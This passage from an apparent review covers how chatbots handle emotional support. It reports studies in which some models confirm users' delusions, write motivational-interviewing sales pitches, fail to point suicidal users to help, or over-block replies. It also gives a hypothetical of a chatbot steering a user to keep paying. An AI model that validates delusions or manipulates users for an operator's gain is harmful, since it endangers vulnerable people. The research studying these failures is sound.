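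So far, extra channels have made conversations feel better in some settings, but these studies don't show that they improve how people fare. Voice also removes the privacy and the time to edit that drew LaForge and colleagues' interviewees to text, although a few of them found a human voice more comforting. A service would do best to offer both and let people switch. Some trainees in *PAL* suggested starting with text and moving to voice once they felt more confident.

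### Limits of the machine

Some of what people miss in a text chatbot is unrelated to the text format. Human counsellors who type also lack the cues that text leaves out, so comparing them with a chatbot helps to separate the limits of text from those of the chatbot.

Human counsellors can also sound scripted, and the problem is not inherent to text. LaForge and colleagues' interviewees complained that human crisis counsellors sent stock phrases and unrequested resources. One compared the exchange to an automated customer-service chatbot. Another asked for something other than breathing exercises, but the counsellor sent them anyway. Better training could reduce this in people and in models.

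A service can have a duty of care without offering a lasting relationship. In Pullmann and colleagues' study, a licensed therapist worked with each participant for up to twelve weeks and was professionally responsible for them. A crisis text counsellor offers no lasting relationship but belongs to a service that can send help. Crisis Text Line does so in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations. A chatbot on its own offers neither a lasting relationship nor a duty of care. It may store what a person said and mention it months later, but nobody wonders why if the person stops writing. *HEART* warns that language models lack clinical training and accountability, however empathetic they sound.

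A developer can meet part of the duty of care by having people oversee the chatbot. In Therabot's trial, staff read its messages and stepped in over safety concerns. A relationship is harder to provide, and its absence may have effects that don't appear in transcripts. Hu and colleagues want future studies to check whether people who use such models become lonelier, depend on them too much or seek less help from other people.

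The good results of typed therapy don't automatically extend to chatbots. Pullmann and colleagues showed that licensed therapists are, on average, nearly as effective when they write to clients as when they meet them by video. The trial didn't test text conversations without a therapist.

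## Where the skills fail

In most training dialogues, the help-seeker cooperates and feels better by the end. A public service will also hear from people who reject everything the chatbot offers, are thinking of suicide, or fear something that isn't happening, and for some of them the reply that best fits the counselling model will be wrong.

### People who reject every reply

In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight experienced counsellors play the kinds of difficult clients they had met in practice. Each counsellor talked to three of eight Chinese chatbots without knowing which was which. In character, the counsellors gave minimal answers, held back the main problem, rejected suggestions and became volatile. In interviews afterwards, they complained that the chatbots offered a little empathy and then advice, took figures of speech literally, and sometimes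 treated a hint of danger as a casual goodbye.

The researchers then built a difficult simulated client with similar habits. They tested 17 systems on 50 hard cases, once with this client and once with an ordinary simulated client, and a language model scored every conversation from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the scores with the difficult client.

| System | Adapting its strategy | Guiding exploration | Keeping the client engaged | Improving mood |
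|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.02 | 2.04 | 1.82 | 1.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.40 | 1.92 | 1.70 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 8B (small general model) | 1.22 | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| SoulChat 2.0 (specialised) | 1.22 | 1.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| CPsyCounX (specialised) | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.4 did best overall, but its mood score fell to about 4.9 with the ordinary client. Part of that fall came from the simulator, which forced the client's mood to worsen on about three turns in ten whatever the chatbot had written, so no supporter could have scored well. The ranking is more informative than the drop because every system faced the same client.

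Chatbots fine-tuned for counselling did no better than a small general model, and some did worse. One of them, CPsyCounX, was trained on the CPsyCounD dialogues, which Hu and colleagues later converted into MI dialogues. Yang and colleagues reasonably suspect that the specialised models learned a routine that works only with cooperative people, but these models are also older, so their training data may not be the only cause.

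One transcript shows a better system, GPT-5.4, adapting to a client who rejected its opening question and demanded concrete help. The model acknowledged the mismatch and suggested wording for a talk with the client's mother. When the client insisted that this would never work, the model switched from ways to persuade the mother to ways to set boundaries with her. By contrast, EmoLLM, a specialised chatbot, kept recommending communication, patience and relaxation to a client who had already called such advice impractical.

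Including difficult clients in the training data helps a model adapt its strategy. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write the supporter's side of 1,000 dialogues with ordinary clients and 1,000 with difficult ones, then fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on each set and on a mixture. Its score for adapting its strategy rose from 1.28 to 2.14 with the ordinary dialogues, 2.50 with the difficult ones and 2.62 with the mixture. Its engagement score reached only 1.68. The difficult client in the test came from the same simulator as those in the training data, so the gain with real people could be smaller.

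In MI, the response to this kind of client is to stop arguing and reflect the resistance. If someone writes, "I've tried all that. You're just a bot," the chatbot could answer, "You've tried plenty already, and I gave you another list. Shall we leave advice out of it tonight?" A developer can also require the chatbot, after two rejected suggestions, to ask what was wrong with them before offering a third.

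### Suicidal thoughts

Suppose a woman who has sounded hopeless for several messages writes, "I've found someone to take the cat. They'll all manage fine." A supporter trained on either counselling model might answer, "You've been making sure everyone is looked after." Coders would count that as a complex reflection. But hopelessness followed by giving away a pet can be a warning sign of suicide, so the supporter should ask her directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" If she says yes, the supporter has to tell her how to reach a person immediately.

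The strategy labels don't prepare a chatbot to help a user at risk of suicide. In ESConv, asking directly about suicide has the same label as "How are you?" In Welivita and Pu's scheme, "Ring the crisis line now" counts as directing, which is a fault. A developer who rewards only replies consistent with MI therefore discourages the chatbot from giving that instruction when the user needs it.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans in conversations with ChatGPT.

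Scienceline reports on a 2025 test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them meant for mental health, in which researchers rated 15 marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that chatbots judged risk adequately at the extremes but failed at levels in between. Caution can also be a problem. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, cites a study in which only 4 per cent of replies to suicide-related queries contained evidence-based prevention content.

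A model may also behave differently in a developer's product than in its maker's own app. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that when chatbots directly answered high-risk prompts, 73.9 per cent of the answers in the apps included a crisis referral, compared with 64.4 per cent through the programming interfaces that developers use to build their own products.

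*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a language model used their notes to draft criteria for a good reply, which they then edited. Three language models checked the replies of 25 models against these criteria. The median model met 71.4 per cent of the weighted criteria and the best met 88.4 per cent. The table breaks down these scores.

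| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Engage with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models mostly avoid doing harm and sound kind, but they are much weaker at de-escalating and at connecting the person with help. The disclaimer row matters least, because the researchers' drafting prompt put that criterion in every task. In 35.3 per cent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. But of the 200 such conversations the researchers read, 94.5 per cent offered some route to human help, though often an incomplete or generic one,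 and the other 5.5 per cent offered none.

Models scored about the same when the danger was greater, meeting 70.0 per cent of the criteria when the person was planning self-harm and 71.9 per cent when the person was acting on a plan. Longer replies scored higher. The leading model's median reply was 747 words, which is a lot to read in a crisis, and the model fell from first place to seventh after an adjustment for length. Another problem was filtering. One model's filter blocked the reply in 34.2 per cent of conversations in which the person was escalating, but in only 0.8 per cent of those about planning suicide.

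Researchers disagree on whether a chatbot should keep talking after giving a referral. Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the open model OLMo 2 32B became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of risk accumulated. He considers this contrary to clinical practice because the person may feel dismissed or abandoned. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* found that only two of six models consistently invited the person to go on. It leaves open which approach is safer, since a firm stop might push someone towards real help. Staying in the conversation while repeating the referral seems the better default, because the chatbot may be the person's only contact until they reach someone, but no trial has settled the question.

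Developers can test a chatbot before release with an open-source tool built by Belli and colleagues. It simulates 100 users with different levels of risk, including none. A judge model then answers up to 35 short questions about each conversation, covering whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, stayed supportive and was honest about the limits of AI. Clinicians answering the same questions had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 with one another, and the judge model agreed with them about as well.

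### False beliefs

Reflections can also harm a person who is losing touch with reality. Suppose a man writes, "The adverts on the buses are for me. I haven't slept in three days in case I miss one." A fluent reflection would be, "It feels as if the whole city is finally speaking to you." This captures his point of view, which MITI's empathy rating rewards, but it also strengthens the delusion.

Clinical guidance for psychosis recommends acknowledging the person's distress without agreeing with the belief, then guiding them towards safety and care. Clinicians call this non-collusive empathy. If a user sees special meaning in adverts and hasn't slept for three days, a chatbot might write, "It sounds frightening to go three days without sleep, always watching for the next advert. I don't read the adverts that way, but going this long without sleep needs a doctor today. Who could be with you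 while you ring?"

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested whether models can do this. They used 40 published accounts of chatbots reinforcing delusions to build 30 simulated people. Each simulated person had 16-turn conversations in two versions. Distress rose in the same way in both, but only one included a delusion. The delusions were that the chatbot was sentient, that the person had a special bond with it, or that the person had received a spiritual revelation.

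Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the simulated person's delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of turns, Llama 3.3 70B in 41 per cent, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61 per cent. Without a delusion in the conversation, all six stayed below 6 per cent on the same measure. The weaker models also did less to protect people when a delusion was present. In the last four turns, when the simulated person mentioned self-harm, suicide or harming others, OLMo 3 7B pointed them to help in 37.2 per cent of ordinary turns but only 8.3 per cent of delusional ones.

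These models recognized the distress, rating it almost equally high in both versions when the researchers had them rate it first. The trouble seems to come from going along with the premise. In delusional conversations, the longer a model had accepted the person's account without question, the less likely it was to intervene, while in ordinary conversations it became slightly more likely to.

Part of the problem is that ESConv has no label for challenging, but restoring Hill's challenge would not be enough. Psychiatrists question a delusion only cautiously, because a blunt challenge can make the person defensive and damage the relationship. Developers need a separate label, with clinician-written examples, for replies that acknowledge the feeling without agreeing with the belief. They also can't rely on users' ratings to find this fault, since lay raters often miss replies that endorse a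 delusion.

Aquilina and colleagues also tried to fix the four open models with prompts. Having a model assess the person's distress before replying reduced harmful replies in ordinary conversations, but not when a delusion was present. Having it summarise the conversation first seemed to make matters worse, probably because the summary repeated the delusion. The one prompt that significantly reduced agreement with delusions had the model judge whether the person held a delusional belief and then write guidance for its own reply. That only works if the model can detect delusions. OLMo missed 80 per cent of the delusional turns, while Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62 per cent of the ordinary ones. A developer with a small model would do better to change the model than to refine the prompt.

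The people in the study were simulated, and it didn't cover common delusions such as delusions of persecution. Models that did well in the study could still fail over weeks of conversation.

### Motivational interviewing as a sales technique

MI involves steering, so a counsellor can use it to steer someone towards a goal that isn't the client's own. In 2016, Miller and Rollnick learned that a diamond company was recruiting a motivational interviewer to help sell its stones. They published a statement that it is unethical to use MI to sell products or to get people to do something for the provider's benefit. They wrote that the client's wellbeing is the whole reason for the conversation.

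Kong and Moon (2025), in *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, tested whether language models follow that rule. They asked each of five models, all from 2024 or earlier, 30 times for help using MI to sell something. Half the requests were about harmful products such as cigarettes, and half were about neutral ones such as diamonds, phones and books. The models complied with 88 of the 150 requests, including all 75 for neutral products.

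Knowing about MI didn't prevent unethical answers. GPT-4o scored 95 per cent on a standard test of MI knowledge, but recognised only 7 of the 88 unethical answers when classifying all 150. A prompt that told models to consider the purpose and ethical use of MI before answering cut the number of unethical answers from 88 to 43. All but one of those 43 were for neutral products, so the models seem to have judged the product rather than how MI was used.

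The models are old, and writing a sales script for phones is a fairly mild offence. A support chatbot could misuse the skills more seriously because its operator earns money when people keep using it. If a user writes, "I'm thinking of cancelling this. I should see my sister more," a chatbot with MI skills could ask, "What have you valued about our talks?" The question is open and warm, and draws out reasons for staying. MI counsellors would recognise the technique, but the founders' rule forbids using it this way.

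Developers can guard against this by writing down which goals the chatbot may pursue and who benefits from each. The list should exclude subscriptions, purchases and time spent in the app. The log of each conversation should also record the change the chatbot is working towards, so that a reviewer can check that the user raised it first.

### Dependence on the chatbot

A user can come to depend on a chatbot, even if nobody intends it, because it is always available and does not tire. Concern that this dependence harms people is stronger than the evidence for it.

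The largest experiment is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have used it more. Everyone had the chatbot, so the study can't show what would have happened without one.

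Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one model fail. The testers marked ten of them as showing emotional dependency. This shows that emotional dependency can occur in long conversations, but not how often it does, because the testers were trying to cause failures.

Some results are more positive. For example, demand for traditional help was greater in Angelucci and colleagues' trial, and loneliness fell faster among students with a well-being app. Effects probably depend on the design and the user. A service could measure its own effect by asking users every month how often they have seen friends or family and comparing their answers with a control group's. It could also have the chatbot ask about other people in the user's life, and treat a cancelled subscription as a possible success.

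### A second model that checks each reply

One safeguard is to have a second model check every reply before the user sees it. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) uses an auditor based on MITI. If a draft scores below a threshold, set midway between the average scores of good and poor human sessions, the auditor returns it with comments for the first model to revise.

The researchers compared 259 simulated conversations with the MITI auditor, 259 with no auditor, and 259 with an auditor that had only general instructions about safety, helpfulness and empathy. The general auditor sent back 0.39 per cent of drafts, while the MITI auditor sent back about a third. With GPT-6 Sol writing the replies, the partnership score rose from 4.55 to 4.97 out of 5, and reflections per question rose from 1.19 to 5.62.

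A ratio of five or six reflections per question should worry a developer, because MITI's threshold for good practice is 2 and a chatbot with so high a ratio asks very few questions. The auditor also scored the replies, so its preferences shaped both the replies and the results. When a clinician on the team compared 48 drafts with their revisions, 30 had improved, 8 had hardly changed and 10 had got worse, in some cases because a supportive statement had replaced an open question. Sixty mental health professionals who rated replies separately gave the revised ones higher marks for safety (4.43 against 4.03) and empathy (4.37 against 4.09).

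The evidence doesn't show that the auditor prevents serious harm. GPT-6 Sol almost never confronted or pressured the simulated clients even without the auditor, so there was little to prevent. MITI also has no code for suicidal risk, and an auditor that discourages directive language might soften "Ring the crisis line now" into an invitation. The risk check therefore has to come first and override both the MITI auditor and the choice of strategy.

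*PsychēChat* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds a risk check into the writing of each reply. The system, which follows the same three stages as ESConv, drafts a reply and predicts how the person might react, including with silence or an outburst of anger. If any predicted reaction looks dangerous, it rewrites the draft until none does. The best version scored 78 out of 100 on a test of emotional support with simulated users, compared with 49 for the model it came from. The higher score doesn't show that the system catches people at risk. A developer who copies the design should also limit the number of attempts and prepare a fixed crisis message, since there may be no safe way to continue ordinary counselling.

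### Risk detection and clinicians

In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) give the fullest account of a live safeguard. They work on Sona, a wellbeing chatbot. Users filled in the PHQ-9, and any answer above zero to its ninth question, about thoughts of death or self-harm, alerted a clinician. In the study's second phase, a language model also read each conversation after it ended and raised an alert if it found signs of suicidal thoughts or danger to others.

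The model detected suicidal thoughts well in clear cases. In an outside set of conversations labelled by four experts, it caught all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and raised false alarms in 2 of 309 others. But those 309 did not include conversations with uncertain signs, the kind that earlier chatbots had failed on.

Of 650 users in the second phase, 172 triggered an alert within 30 days. Clinicians began trying to contact them after 11.5 minutes on average, but reached only 73, or 42 per cent. Most of those who could be assessed were not in immediate danger, but one was. That person had not responded to calls, emails or texts after the first alert. Thirty days later, after another alert, they answered a text and described suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan. The clinician had the county crisis service arrange a visit.

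Of the 99 users whom clinicians never reached, 55 kept talking to the chatbot. The chatbot was the only way left to reach them, so it must be able to ask direct questions and repeat a referral itself. The detection model runs only on finished conversations, so it can't change a reply while the person is still there. Sona had separate instructions to ask a direct safety question when several warning signs appeared together.

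The study has no comparison group, and company staff helped write it, so it shows that such a service can run but not that it saves lives. The follow-up workload could also be large. The researchers recruited people with at least mild symptoms for this phase, and about a quarter needed a follow-up. At that rate, a service with 100,000 similar users would have roughly 26,000 people to contact in the first month. Clinicians worked five days a week, and 8 of the 50 alerts from conversations arrived at the weekend.

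Users need to know in advance that a real person might call. Several interviewees welcomed the call but had not expected a real person, even though the app had told them it might happen. One suggested a separate page at sign-up instead of a line in the terms of service.

### What the law allows

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy in the state, including therapy delivered by AI. Professionals may use AI for paperwork and similar support, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

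A chatbot that offers support short of psychotherapy may fall within that last exemption. But the act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. A company that advertises its chatbot's fidelity to a counselling method weakens its claim to the exemption, so the decision to fine-tune on Hill's skills has legal as well as technical consequences.

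Other states chose different rules in 2025. Nevada barred companies from presenting AI as capable of providing professional mental health care. Utah permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It also restricts advertising within conversations, which addresses part of the problem that Miller and Rollnick raised. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to crisis services. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm.

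These rules are still changing, so a developer should check the current text in every state where the chatbot will be available. In October 2026, Glasner and colleagues wrote that state frameworks were only beginning to emerge and that there was no established standard for how a generative chatbot should respond to a crisis. An operator could therefore meet California's requirement with a protocol that has not been shown to protect users.
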